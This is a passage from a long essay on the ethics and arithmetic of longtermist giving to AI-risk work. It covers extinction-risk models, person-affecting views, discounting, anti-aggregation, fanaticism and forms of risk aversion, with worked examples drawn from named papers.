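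A high risk of extinction defeats the argument from large future populations only if those populations take a long time to arrive. Thorstad recalculates several published population estimates with a 20% risk per century. MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10^16 lives on Earth falls to 4 × 10^10, but the estimate for the Solar System falls only to 4 × 10^19, because the calculation assumes that the Solar System is full from the start. This partly favors the longtermists, since even a short-lived civilisation would be astronomically valuable if its population grew quickly enough, which is most plausible for minds that run on computers.

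### Replies from uncertainty

Critics of Thorstad mostly accept the algebra but deny that anyone should be confident that the risk is constant. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* begins with the 0.1% yearly risk used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. That rate implies a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds reasonable, but also a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Hardly anyone would assert the last two figures directly, and the essay attributes them to the assumption that we know the rate and that it never changes.

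If the rate of risk is constant and a donor's money removes a given fraction of it, uncertainty about the rate doesn't change the gain. The gain is 0.1v whether the rate is 20%, 2% or anything else, so it is also 0.1v on average. Uncertainty increases the gain only if there is some chance that later risk is far lower than present risk.

The same essay explains why we might expect this with AI. Humanity faces the risk of an asteroid strike every year, but may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. Such systems may also turn out to be impossible, in which case they never posed a danger, or a benign system might permanently suppress the remaining risks. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. In the model above, this would make the donor's cut in risk worth about 10v or 20v, at least a hundred times the constant-risk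 figure. When a reader asks why the 5% isn't 0.5% or 50%, the author admits that it is a personal judgement.

Other defenders argue that nothing in Thorstad's papers reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe by enough to matter. If there is only a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is attainable, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we attain it, that value is divided by 100. If low birth rates divide it by another 100, Newberry's 10^30 expected lives become 10^26, and a one-in-a-billion cut in risk is still worth 10^17 lives. The total would fall to the level of ordinary charity only if the chance of a huge future fell about as fast as its size grew, and it is hard to see why anyone should be sure that it does.

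The arithmetic is right, and a donor who maximises expected value over every possibility can't easily avoid its conclusion. But the case for AI risk work, which began as a warning that AI might kill everyone, now requires some chance that AI, space settlement or something else will make humanity almost perfectly safe for millions of years. Someone could easily accept the warning and still find such lasting safety far-fetched.

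### Does preventing one disaster lead to safety?

Averaging over models also assumes that preventing a catastrophe puts humanity on course for an ordinary future, with the usual chance of lasting safety. Grilo questions this in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* Spending on extinction risk makes the worst futures less likely, but Grilo expects most of that probability to shift to futures that are only slightly better. A world that narrowly escapes extinction in 2049, for example, may go extinct in 2050. Similarly, if a pen disappears from a desk while its owner is out of the room for ten minutes, it is probably still in the house, though it could conceivably be in another country.

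Grilo knows of no detailed model showing how a cut in near-term risk raises the chance of an astronomically good future. Researchers have only guessed at the connection. The gap matters because the missing number can change the answer by a factor of 2,000. Let q be the share of prevented catastrophes that lead to lasting safety, while the remaining cases face a 20% risk in every century that follows. The donor's cut is then worth

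**0.02 × [10,000q + 5(1 − q)] × v**

This gives a gain of 200v if q is 100%, 2.1v if q is 1%, and 0.1v if q is zero.

Grilo's calculation goes further than the objection justifies. Grilo assumes that the effect on a future's probability shrinks exponentially as the future's value grows, which makes the benefit of reaching the best futures practically zero. There is no more evidence for this exponential decline than for the view Grilo is attacking. The pen is also a poor comparison if safety has a threshold. A world where the first superintelligent system does what people intend might go straight from grave danger to lasting security, with few futures in between.

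The value of q probably depends on the kind of AI risk work. Stopping one company from releasing a dangerous system may only delay the disaster until a competitor builds another. A method that made all such systems reliably safe would be much more likely to end the danger. A donor who gives to benefit the far future therefore has reason to prefer the second kind of work, even if the first removes more risk this decade.

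### How the answer varies with the assumptions

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, another Rethink Priorities report, tests how much these choices matter across 20 scenarios, which combine four paths for risk with five for the value of each year. Risk may stay constant, fall after one perilous period, return in a second one, or decline gradually. Value may stay constant, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or rise steeply and level off. The model works in years instead of centuries, so it can represent efforts whose effects soon fade.

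Suppose an action removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If risk and value stay constant, the action is worth about 0.0005 years of the world as it is today. If there is a single perilous period, it is worth 0.009 years. If value also grows with the cube of time, as it might when people spread through space in every direction, it is worth about 55,000 years, or about six million times as much. Adding a second perilous period, with the default settings, lowers the result by only about a fifth.

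Muñoz Morán counts one year of today's world as 8 billion people living at 85% of full quality, or 6.8 billion healthy years. At $100 per healthy year, it would be worth paying up to $340 million for the five-year action in the most modest scenario and $6 billion in the time of perils with constant value. With cubic growth, the limit would be about $37 quadrillion, or more than three centuries of the world's current output. Nobody can say which scenario is right, so no single price deserves much trust, and Muñoz Morán warns against relying on any particular figure.

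The report also highlights persistence, meaning how long an effort keeps the risk down. The next government might repeal a law limiting the computing power available for AI, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. If risk and value stay constant, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth nearly ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half, because humanity may well be extinct by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many efforts last longer than 50 years, partly because someone else would probably have taken the same step sooner or later. A donor can investigate how long a law, an institution or a technical method is likely to remain in use much more easily than the population of the galaxy.

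When Rethink Priorities posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers noticed a weakness in all 20 scenarios. In the time-of-perils scenarios, the risk never falls below one in 10,000 *per year*, about a hundred times the later risk in the calculation that gave 200v. At that level, even a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have only about a 10^-43 chance of surviving another million, which is hard to believe. Muñoz Morán agreed that the risk is unlikely to stay the same over such long periods, but said it might rise as well as fall.

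The choice of a minimum matters because the value of reaching safety is roughly v divided by the later risk. One commenter cites a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that the long-run risk will be one in a million per century. At that level of risk, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 20,000v instead of 200v. We have no track record for estimating risks this small, and no civilisation whose survival we could study.

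### Other ways to enlarge the future

The donor still needs a reason to prevent extinction in particular. The usual one is Parfit's argument that survivors of a lesser disaster would rebuild, so only extinction has permanent effects. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors have, and compare three accounts of how people decide how many to have.

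In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so people can afford larger families and the population recovers. Parfit's reasoning holds here. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that kills half the population may leave it permanently half as large. In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern birth rates, a shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent on children costs parents more in lost pay. With standard settings, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people eventually reduces the population by an even larger share. Alexandrie and Eden treat this result as a possibility because it depends on uncertain settings.

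They regard another finding as more robust. Suppose a nuclear war destroys half the world's people and half its factories, homes and machines. Each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages do not change, and in economic models people have no reason to have more children. The future population is therefore also half what it would have been without the war.

To compare the value of preventing different disasters, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives that a disaster would destroy by the share of present lives it would destroy. The ratio is 1 for both extinction and this war. They assume that the last dollar governments spend in each area saves the same number of present lives. If so, a philanthropist who cares about all generations should favor the areas with the highest ratios, and has no reason to put extinction ahead of this war. This is a strong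 assumption, since governments plainly don't weigh risks that carefully. Grilo objects in a forum post, also titled *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, that spending rarely affects disasters of only one size. Preparing for pandemics makes both mild and fatal ones less likely, so work aimed at one kind also helps prevent the other, which makes the difference between the options less clear.

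The same logic suggests that saving lives today could, oddly, rival AI risk work. Alexandrie and Eden use an estimate that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. Another $40,000 of capital, the world average per person, would keep the extra person from leaving everyone slightly poorer. In the Barro–Becker model, spending this $45,000 makes the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. If the future holds 10^24 lives, each $100 adds 2.75 × 10^11 lives, about a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill expect from $100 spent on biosecurity.

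Alexandrie and Eden make that comparison with biosecurity and asteroid detection, where the assumed effects are small, but AI risk work does better. A billion dollars buys about 22,000 of their packages, which enlarge the future by as much as removing 0.03 basis points of extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the same money spent on AI removes 0.1 basis points, between three and four times as much. The size of the future does not affect this comparison, because both options add a fraction of it. The result depends heavily on whether the population stays larger forever, and Alexandrie and Eden doubt that the Barro–Becker model will hold indefinitely. They offer the package as an illustration, not a recommendation.

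A donor could also try to make the future better instead of longer or more populous. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people alive today may be able to influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. In the constant-risk model, making every century 1% better is worth 1% of the expected future. If the extinction risk this century is 20%, reducing it to 19.2%, a relative cut of 4%, is worth the same amount. This holds whether later centuries are safe or dangerous, because both options add value only if humanity survives. Nobody has a good estimate of what either would cost, just as nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a prevented disaster leads to safety.

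## Deciding how much future people should count

Even a donor who knew exactly how many people will live in the future, and how safe later centuries will be, could doubt that they should choose where to give based on those numbers. The calculations so far assume that every extra happy person is a gain, that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today, and that tiny benefits to many people can add up to outweigh large benefits to a few. Moral philosophers dispute all three assumptions, and dropping any one of them can change the result.

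### Is it good to create a happy person?

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, no matter who enjoys it. Creating a happy person is then as good as adding the same amount of welfare to an existing life. The philosopher Jan Narveson held instead that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* uses this contrast to introduce person-affecting views. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they don't seem to have wronged anyone, since no child is worse off.

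An AI system that killed everyone would do terrible harm to the 8.2 billion people now alive, but on a person-affecting view the 10^16 people who would never be born lose nothing. Thornley points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that on these views we typically have no duty, other things being equal, to make it more likely that extra people will exist. Preventing extinction is then worth only what it does for present people. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to develop advanced AI starts from the same assumption.

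The main difficulty for person-affecting views is that our choices easily change who is born. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had waited a month, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Large policies alter the timing of nearly every conception. In one of Parfit's examples, few of us would exist if nobody had invented the railway.

Parfit imagined a community deciding whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the people living in the worse period would never have existed under conservation, because their ancestors would have conceived at different times or with different partners. So long as their lives are worth living, the community hasn't made any of them worse off. On a person-affecting view, it has done nothing wrong, which is very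 hard to believe. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The total view avoids it because the conserved future contains more welfare.

A donor who accepted the person-affecting verdict would have to say that even climate policy benefits no one born after the next few generations. Several philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion without adopting the total view. Melinda Roberts argues that, before the community chooses, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of being born under either policy. Conservation improves that person's prospects, she argues, because they will be better off under it if they are born. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, instead compares each person in one future with a counterpart in the other.

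Roberts's reply may save the case for conservation, but it does little to support the argument from numbers. On Roberts's account, a choice is wrong only if it makes someone who exists in the resulting future worse off. If humanity goes extinct, there are no future people to be worse off.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every view of this family fails. Suppose we can create either Amy, with a life barely worth living (welfare level 1), or Bobby, with an excellent one (level 100). On a narrow person-affecting view, which looks only at how particular individuals fare, either choice is permissible. But if we could also create both at level 10, creating Amy alone looks wrong because she could have had 10, and creating both looks wrong because Bobby could have had 100. Only creating Bobby alone is still permissible, so adding an option that nobody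 should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

This is strange but perhaps not a decisive objection, since what we owe people often depends on what else we could have done for them. On wide views, if we create one of two possible people, we should create the better-off one. Thornley uses a separate case against these views and concludes that governments should plausibly do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

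Anyone who gives up person-affecting views needs an alternative, and the total view has a serious problem of its own. It implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It bears directly on the largest population estimates. Newberry's figures for Earth are 10^14 biological lives or 10^18 digital ones. If each digital life were only a thousandth as good as a biological one, the digital future would still be ten times better on the total view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers share Parfit's aversion to the repugnant conclusion, though some reply that nearly every credible theory has a similar implication.

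Many people's intuitions fit neither view. They think it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. Defenders of this view, called the asymmetry, have to explain why misery counts against creating a person if happiness doesn't count in favor. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) reviews the many further difficulties in applying the asymmetry to uncertain choices, which include every choice about the far future.

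The asymmetry can also turn the argument from numbers into an argument against humanity's survival. Suppose 10^16 people are still to come, and one in a thousand will have a life that is worse than no life at all. Those ten trillion miserable lives then count against survival, and only the interests of present people count in its favor. A defender of the asymmetry can say that happy lives may offset miserable ones without giving us a reason to create anyone. That avoids the conclusion that extinction would be better than survival, but it still doesn't make a larger future better.

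### Discounting lives for being later

Someone who thinks happy lives are good can still give the future less weight by discounting it. Economists discount partly because an extra dollar will mean less to future people if they are richer, and partly because a benefit planned for the year 2500 may never reach anybody. A more controversial reason is pure time preference, which counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. Ord writes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that philosophers almost uniformly think the rate of pure time preference should be zero, while economic analyses by default use a higher rate, such as 1% a year.

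This rate is different from the overall rate that governments apply to public projects, though the two are easy to confuse. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled*, and the experts recommended an average overall rate of 2.27%. That figure includes an allowance for growing wealth, which makes sense for money because a person in 2500 who is ten times as rich as we are would gain less from an extra dollar. The allowance doesn't make sense for lives, because that person wouldn't lose less by dying.

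At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, a life in 100 years is worth 37% of a life today, and a life in 500 years is worth 0.7%. One death today would then count as much as 145 deaths in 500 years, so it would be right to save one person now by a method that kills 100 people in 500 years. By the same reasoning, someone in 1526 could have justified killing 100 of us to save one neighbor.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit made the classic case against this kind of discounting in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They went through the reasons people give for it and argued that each justifies something else. If later benefits are less certain, we should multiply them by a lower probability. We may be entitled to favor our own children over distant descendants, but such ties don't excuse inflicting grave harm on strangers.

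Perhaps the best argument for discounting is that without it, people alive now might have to make ruinous sacrifices for almost endless future generations. Cowen and Parfit replied that we should then limit the sacrifices morality can demand, instead of pretending that later suffering is less bad. Effects in the far future are often less certain, and we often have weaker ties to the people they affect. The same is true of effects far away, but nobody proposes to value a life less for every mile between it and us.

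If a donor discounts anyway, the argument from numbers becomes much weaker. Ord notes that at 1% a year, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts for a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. At that rate, a future with a constant population is worth only about 100 years of the present world, however long it lasts. If $1 billion of AI risk work lowers the risk by one basis point, the work then costs about $1,220 per life, the same as for a donor who counts only people now alive. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it would cost about $122 per life.

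These results depend on slow population growth. Discounting sharply reduces the weight of people in the distant future, but it does much less if the population becomes very large soon. On Newberry's figures, a full Solar System would hold some 2.4 billion times the present population. A discount of 1% a year takes about 2,200 years to cancel that factor. If people or digital minds filled the Solar System sooner, a year of their lives would outweigh a year of ours even after discounting. As Greaves and MacAskill concede, a modest discount therefore defeats the argument if the population stays on Earth. A donor who expects very rapid expansion would need a higher rate or another objection to reject it.

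### Comparisons that no discount rate changes

Ord found a class of choices in which the discount rate doesn't affect the answer. The idea came from a paper by the economist Charles Jones on whether the economic benefits of advanced AI could justify a risk of extinction. Ord noticed that the rate of pure time preference made no difference in Jones's main model, and worked out why.

Let V be the value of the whole future. To find it, we multiply the number of people alive at each moment by their average welfare and by whatever discount applies, and add up the results. Now suppose a technology would make welfare k times as high at every moment, but humanity has only a probability s of surviving its development. The discounts stay the same, so the improved future is worth k × V, and the gamble is worth s × k × V. It breaks even when

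**s × k × V = V, or s = 1/k**

V cancels out, along with the discount rate, the number of future people and the pattern of later extinction risk. It is worth accepting up to a 50% chance of extinction if the technology would double everyone's welfare, and up to a 90% chance if it would make life ten times better.

Ord finds that last figure disconcerting, but points out that a gamble can be better than nothing and still be a bad deal. If developing AI more slowly and carefully would bring the same benefits with less risk, it is the better option. The discount rate then matters again, because we have to weigh the years of delay against how much they reduce the risk.

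The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the improvement multiplies welfare by the same factor throughout the future and doesn't change the size of the population or the risks that come later. Advanced AI would probably change both. Still, the result helps a donor who is choosing between preventing extinction and permanently improving the future. Under Ord's assumptions, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19.2% is worth as much as making every century 1% better, whatever the discount rate. The result doesn't help the donor compare either option with mosquito nets, whose main benefits come within a lifetime.

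### Can many small claims outweigh a large one?

Even a donor who counts every future life in full may refuse to add them up. Suppose a bystander sees an unconscious man on a railway track and can stop the train by pulling a lever, which will make every passenger slightly late. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are, even if their combined inconvenience is a greater loss than one death. No passenger suffers the sum of the delays, so none has a complaint as strong as the man's. It also seems disrespectful to weigh a few lost minutes against his life.

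Philosophers who draw this lesson hold anti-aggregative views. The strictest compare people's claims one at a time and meet the strongest claim, no matter how many people have weaker ones. Others let numbers count when the harms are similar. They might save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death, but would never let someone die to prevent any number of headaches.

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this reasoning to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. In philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. A donor who moves money from bed nets to reducing extinction risk would have to justify the decision to a parent whose child may die of malaria.

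On this approach, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the donation improves that person's prospects. Future people's claims are then extremely weak, because any particular possible person has almost no chance of existing, whatever the donor does. A man produces about two trillion sperm in a lifetime, and a woman has some 350,000 eggs. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, adds that even if existing benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty.

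The same reasoning also weakens the case for some work that protects people now alive. Curran describes a philanthropist who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation it saves 50 lives, but it improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. To test whether so small a risk can be weighed against a near-certain death, Curran asks whether we would be justified in refusing to save a stranger to avoid that risk ourselves. It seems we wouldn't, since someone who sees a child choking across the road must cross to help, despite a tiny chance of a fatal accident.

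The philanthropist might instead consider the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If the 100 million risks were independent, this would favor the research, because about 50 people would survive thanks to it. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so the research will almost certainly save nobody, and the philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that 50 others will live in their place.

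This reasoning seems to rule out some ordinary disaster planning too. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's ten million residents. Engineers could protect them, but the money would otherwise save one dying patient. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet each resident's claim is far weaker than the patient's. Most of us would think a government should protect the city.

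Curran replies that we can judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A country that prepares for many disasters can be confident of saving lives eventually, whereas no practical number of long-term projects would give the same confidence. But Curran admits that the reply has gaps. On the strict view, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still rank below saving one patient for certain, and a useless project could qualify by being part of a successful programme. Curran suspects that no moral theory can consistently require us to stop the train and permit us to attend to catastrophic risks.

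An AI catastrophe would also kill identifiable people alive today, and each of them has as real a claim as the child with malaria. Rethink Priorities concedes that even a contractualist should prefer AI risk work to bed nets if such a catastrophe is likely enough and the donor can reduce the risk by enough. But it doubts that most people's estimates are that high.

How much is enough depends partly on the donor's budget. Suppose a net costs $5 and protects one child, and nets save one life per $4,000. Then one net in 800 saves a life, so each child's risk of death falls by 12.5 basis points. If a billion dollars of AI risk work lowers extinction risk by one basis point, each living person's risk falls by one basis point, and the child's claim is 12.5 times stronger than any one of theirs. More money for nets protects more children without strengthening any one child's claim, while more money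 for AI risk work increases the benefit to every person. If returns stayed constant, the child's claim would be 2.5 million times stronger for a donor with $5,000, and the claims would be equal for a donor with $12.5 billion.

It is odd for the right cause to depend on the size of the gift, especially when small donors contribute to a common effort. Giving limited weight to the number of people helped could also change the result. Rethink Priorities would help one person with a 50% risk of death before 200 people with a 1% risk each, but accepts that 1,000 people with a 49% risk each could take priority over that person. The 12.5 to 1 ratio between the claims here lies between these cases. If numbers can still count when claims are that unequal, spending the billion dollars on AI risk work is better, because it saves an expected 820,000 present lives, while the nets save 250,000.

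Absolute priority for the strongest claim is hard to defend, because we would have to save one identified person rather than any number of people whose names we don't yet know. Heikkinen therefore follows the philosopher Johann Frick in treating the strongest claim as only part of what makes an act right. The number of people who benefit can then matter too. To keep the verdict against AI research, Heikkinen assumes that its expected value isn't overwhelmingly greater, but with 10^16 future lives it would be.

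### What is left of the far future

The table compares what each view does to a future of 10^16 lives.

| View | Weight of the far future | What the case for AI risk work rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Total view without discounting | Full | The number of future people |
| Person-affecting view | Zero | The danger to people now alive |
| Asymmetry | Zero for happy lives, negative for miserable ones | Present people, and how few future lives would be miserable |
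| 1% yearly discount | About one century's worth, if the population stays constant | The next few generations |
| Anti-aggregative view | Full, but small claims can't add up to override much stronger ones | How much it lowers each person's risk |

A donor who finds several of these views plausible also has to decide how to split the money between them.

Thorstad thinks neutrality about creating happy people may withstand even astronomical population estimates, while many other objections would be stronger if the estimates were lower. He is right that discounting is one of these. Neutrality gives zero value to adding happy people, however many there are, but a discount only divides the total, so a population that is large enough and arrives soon enough can make up for the discount.

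People who give the future its full weight, but deny that it overrides their other duties, must explain why those duties don't give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen argues that the usual examples of duties giving way are misleading. We may lie to a murderer to save ten people, but each of the ten has far more to lose than the murderer does from hearing a lie. Letting one person die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a fingernail still seems wrong, even though the total at stake might be greater. Extinction resembles both cases, because most of the total comes from people who would otherwise never exist, but everyone alive would also lose their life, as the child with malaria would.

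## Handling tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Even if the donor gives every future life its full weight, the case for AI risk work still assumes that they should maximise expected value. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Many people would not give up a certain benefit for such a small chance. Others doubt that anyone knows the odds, or can even tell whether the gift makes a catastrophe less likely.

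### Giving up a sure thing for a long shot

If someone must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16, the expected value rule favors the gamble, because it saves 10,000 people in expectation. Yet the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. Fanaticism is the view that such a trade can be right however tiny the chance, if the possible gain is large enough.

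A fanatic is easy to exploit. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, describes a stranger who asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension in return. If the listener still thinks the chance is too small to justify paying, the stranger can promise more days.

Refusing such offers consistently is surprisingly hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives 100 years, with the chance again cut by a thousandth, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years but had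 less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first has to accept one of two views. One is that some swap was a mistake, and would have been a mistake however many years the devil had offered for that small loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The other is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is still not better than the first. Accepting this means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

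The most natural defense of timidity is that value has a ceiling. Perhaps a person already promised a billion happy years gains very little from another billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this much less plausible for other goods, and point out that extra years of misery don't seem to get less bad as they add up. If the ceiling applies to all the good there has ever been, today's decisions also depend on the distant past, because a donor can't know how much another million lives would add without knowing how close the total already is to the ceiling.

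Wilkinson (2020) develops this last point in *In Defense of Fanaticism* with the example of ancient Egypt, whose people nobody can now help or harm. People who reject fanaticism may also prefer the safe option today even though they know that learning more about the past would make them prefer the long shot, whatever they learned. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil.

But fanatics' judgments also depend on distant events in strange ways. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that complete independence from remote events conflicts with the very modest principle that a gamble is better if it gives a greater chance of reaching some levels of good and no smaller chance of reaching any other. This weakens the Egyptian example, but it doesn't resolve the opposing view's problems. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against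 fanaticism can't be satisfied in full generality.

Fanaticism also gives less support to AI risk work than it seems to. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. A donor who reasoned this way might have to fund some religious or cosmological gamble instead of AI risk work. In *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, Harris describes a charity that hopes to preserve life indefinitely by simulating brains, though Harris admits this is probably physically impossible. If fanaticism were the only argument for AI risk work, it would be an equally good argument for that charity.

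### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest alternative is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man of his time would die within the day. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers one in two quadrillion, about the chance of a fair coin landing tails 51 times in a row.

Kosonen argues that the case for AI risk work holds up even under a rule that ignores tiny probabilities. The danger itself is not that improbable, since even the cautious estimate for AI is one in 1,000 this century. However, what such a rule ignores depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Extinction in any given hour, such as between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055, is extremely improbable, but it would be mad to ignore the whole danger for that reason. Kosonen therefore considers a rule that leaves out only the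 very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small total probability. This rule would probably still count extinction, because there is a fair chance of better futures and a fair chance of worse ones.

Such a rule might still exclude space settlement and digital minds, and with them most of the expected future population. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives Kosonen's reply that, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI risk work still saves as many lives as bed nets, 2.5 per $10,000, if 25 billion people live in the far future. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, about 137 million are born each year, so 25 billion births take 182 years.

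The arithmetic is correct, and the threshold is low. If the yearly risk of extinction never changes, humanity needs an expected lifespan of 265 years from today (sometimes rounded to 250) to have those 182 expected years beyond the first century. That lifespan is an average, and at that level of risk humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 184 years. The chance of extinction would be 31% per century, nearly twice Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century.

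The other premises deserve more suspicion. Kosonen takes the effect of the money from Greaves and MacAskill, who had no hard evidence for it. If the real effect is a tenth as large, the money does as much good as bed nets only if humanity's expected lifespan is at least about 1,900 years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of around 5% per century. If the risk is a constant one in six per century, bed nets do as much good once the effect is two and a half times smaller. The original argument, with its 10^14 lives, would still hold if the effect were a thousand times smaller.

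The assumed birth rate matters too. In the low-fertility projection by Spears and colleagues, only 26 billion more people will ever be born, and at Kosonen's rate nearly 14 billion of them would be born in the next hundred years. That leaves about half as many later people as the argument needs. AI risk work would still narrowly beat nets, by 3.4 lives to 2.5, if the donor also counted everyone alive today or born this century, but then the far future would no longer decide the matter.

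A donor who ignores tiny probabilities still has no reason to ignore a 1% chance that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, if that is their estimate, since 1% is far above any threshold anyone has proposed. That chance alone adds more than a trillion expected lives. Ignoring tiny probabilities therefore barely weakens the case for AI risk work, unless the donor is nearly certain that humanity will die out or dwindle soon.

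### One donor's chance or everyone's?

So far, donors applying the rule have ignored unlikely *futures*. They might instead ignore the tiny chance that their gift makes any difference. Kosonen considers this the best of the objections based on tiny probabilities. On the figures above, each dollar lowers the risk by one part in 10^14. If returns stay constant, a donor would need to give $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold, but only five cents to reach Monton's. Since nobody has a principled way to choose between these thresholds, the rule gives very little guidance to anyone giving an amount between the two.

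Ignoring tiny probabilities also works badly when many people do it. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and a great many defense systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Launching has a small cost. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody launches and the asteroid strikes, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Voters who ignored the tiny chance of deciding an election would have the same problem.

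Kosonen argues that the objection fails either way. If people should consider what they can achieve together, so should donors to AI risk work, and their combined chance is not negligible. If people should consider only their own chances, following the rule lets the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

A reader of *Summary* comments that donors can't choose what everyone else does. Someone who cares only about consequences should compare the options available to them, and the group's probability isn't part of any of those options. This is a fair objection to Kosonen's first alternative. But such a person has no obvious reason to ignore small chances, since a life saved by the ten-thousandth donor is worth as much as one saved by the first.

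Pooling also helps only when the separate chances add up. If a million people pay the stranger from the seventh dimension, they are no more likely to be rewarded than one person would be, because the stranger is either lying to all of them or to none. AI risk work falls between this case and the asteroid. More money pays for more attempts, but if making advanced AI safe turns out to be impossible, all the attempts fail together. A donor should therefore ask how likely it is that the field as a whole can succeed before working out the effect of a single gift.

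### Three kinds of caution

People who dislike long shots can give them less weight without ignoring them completely. What counts as cautious, though, depends on what they want to avoid. Suppose ten patients will die without treatment, and an old dam has a 2% chance of bursting and killing 1,500 people. A donor can either treat the patients, which is certain to save them, or repair the dam, which cuts the chance that it bursts to 1%. In expectation, the repair saves 15 lives and the treatment saves ten.

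A donor averse to *making no difference* worries that the money will achieve nothing. One way to represent this is to square the probability of success. The repair's 1% chance of saving anyone then becomes 0.01%, so the repair counts as saving 0.15 lives, while the treatment still counts as saving ten.

A donor averse to the *worst outcomes* cares about how badly things could go, no matter who causes or prevents it. Suppose this donor counts the dam's bursting at twice its real probability. With the treatment, the weighted number of deaths is 4% of 1,500, or 60. With the repair, it is 2% of 1,500 plus the ten patients, or 40. The repair wins by more than before. It would win even if only 900 people lived below the dam, though the treatment would then have the higher expected value. Both calculations resemble, in simpler form, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's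 weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability.

Aversion to *unknown odds* matters when the probabilities are in doubt. Suppose engineers' estimates of how much the repair lowers the risk range from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. A donor who judges each option by its least favorable estimate will count the repair as saving 1.5 lives.

| What the donor wants to avoid | Treating the patients | Repairing the dam | Choice |
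|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (expected value) | 10 lives saved | 15 lives saved | Repair |
| Making no difference | 10 lives saved | 0.15 lives saved | Treatment |
| The worst outcomes | 60 weighted deaths | 40 weighted deaths | Repair |
| Unknown odds | 10 lives saved | 1.5 lives saved | Treatment |

AI risk work resembles the repair, though the odds are far longer and far more lives are at stake, so being "risk-averse" can count for or against it. These attitudes to risk can also change the ranking of published cost-effectiveness estimates.

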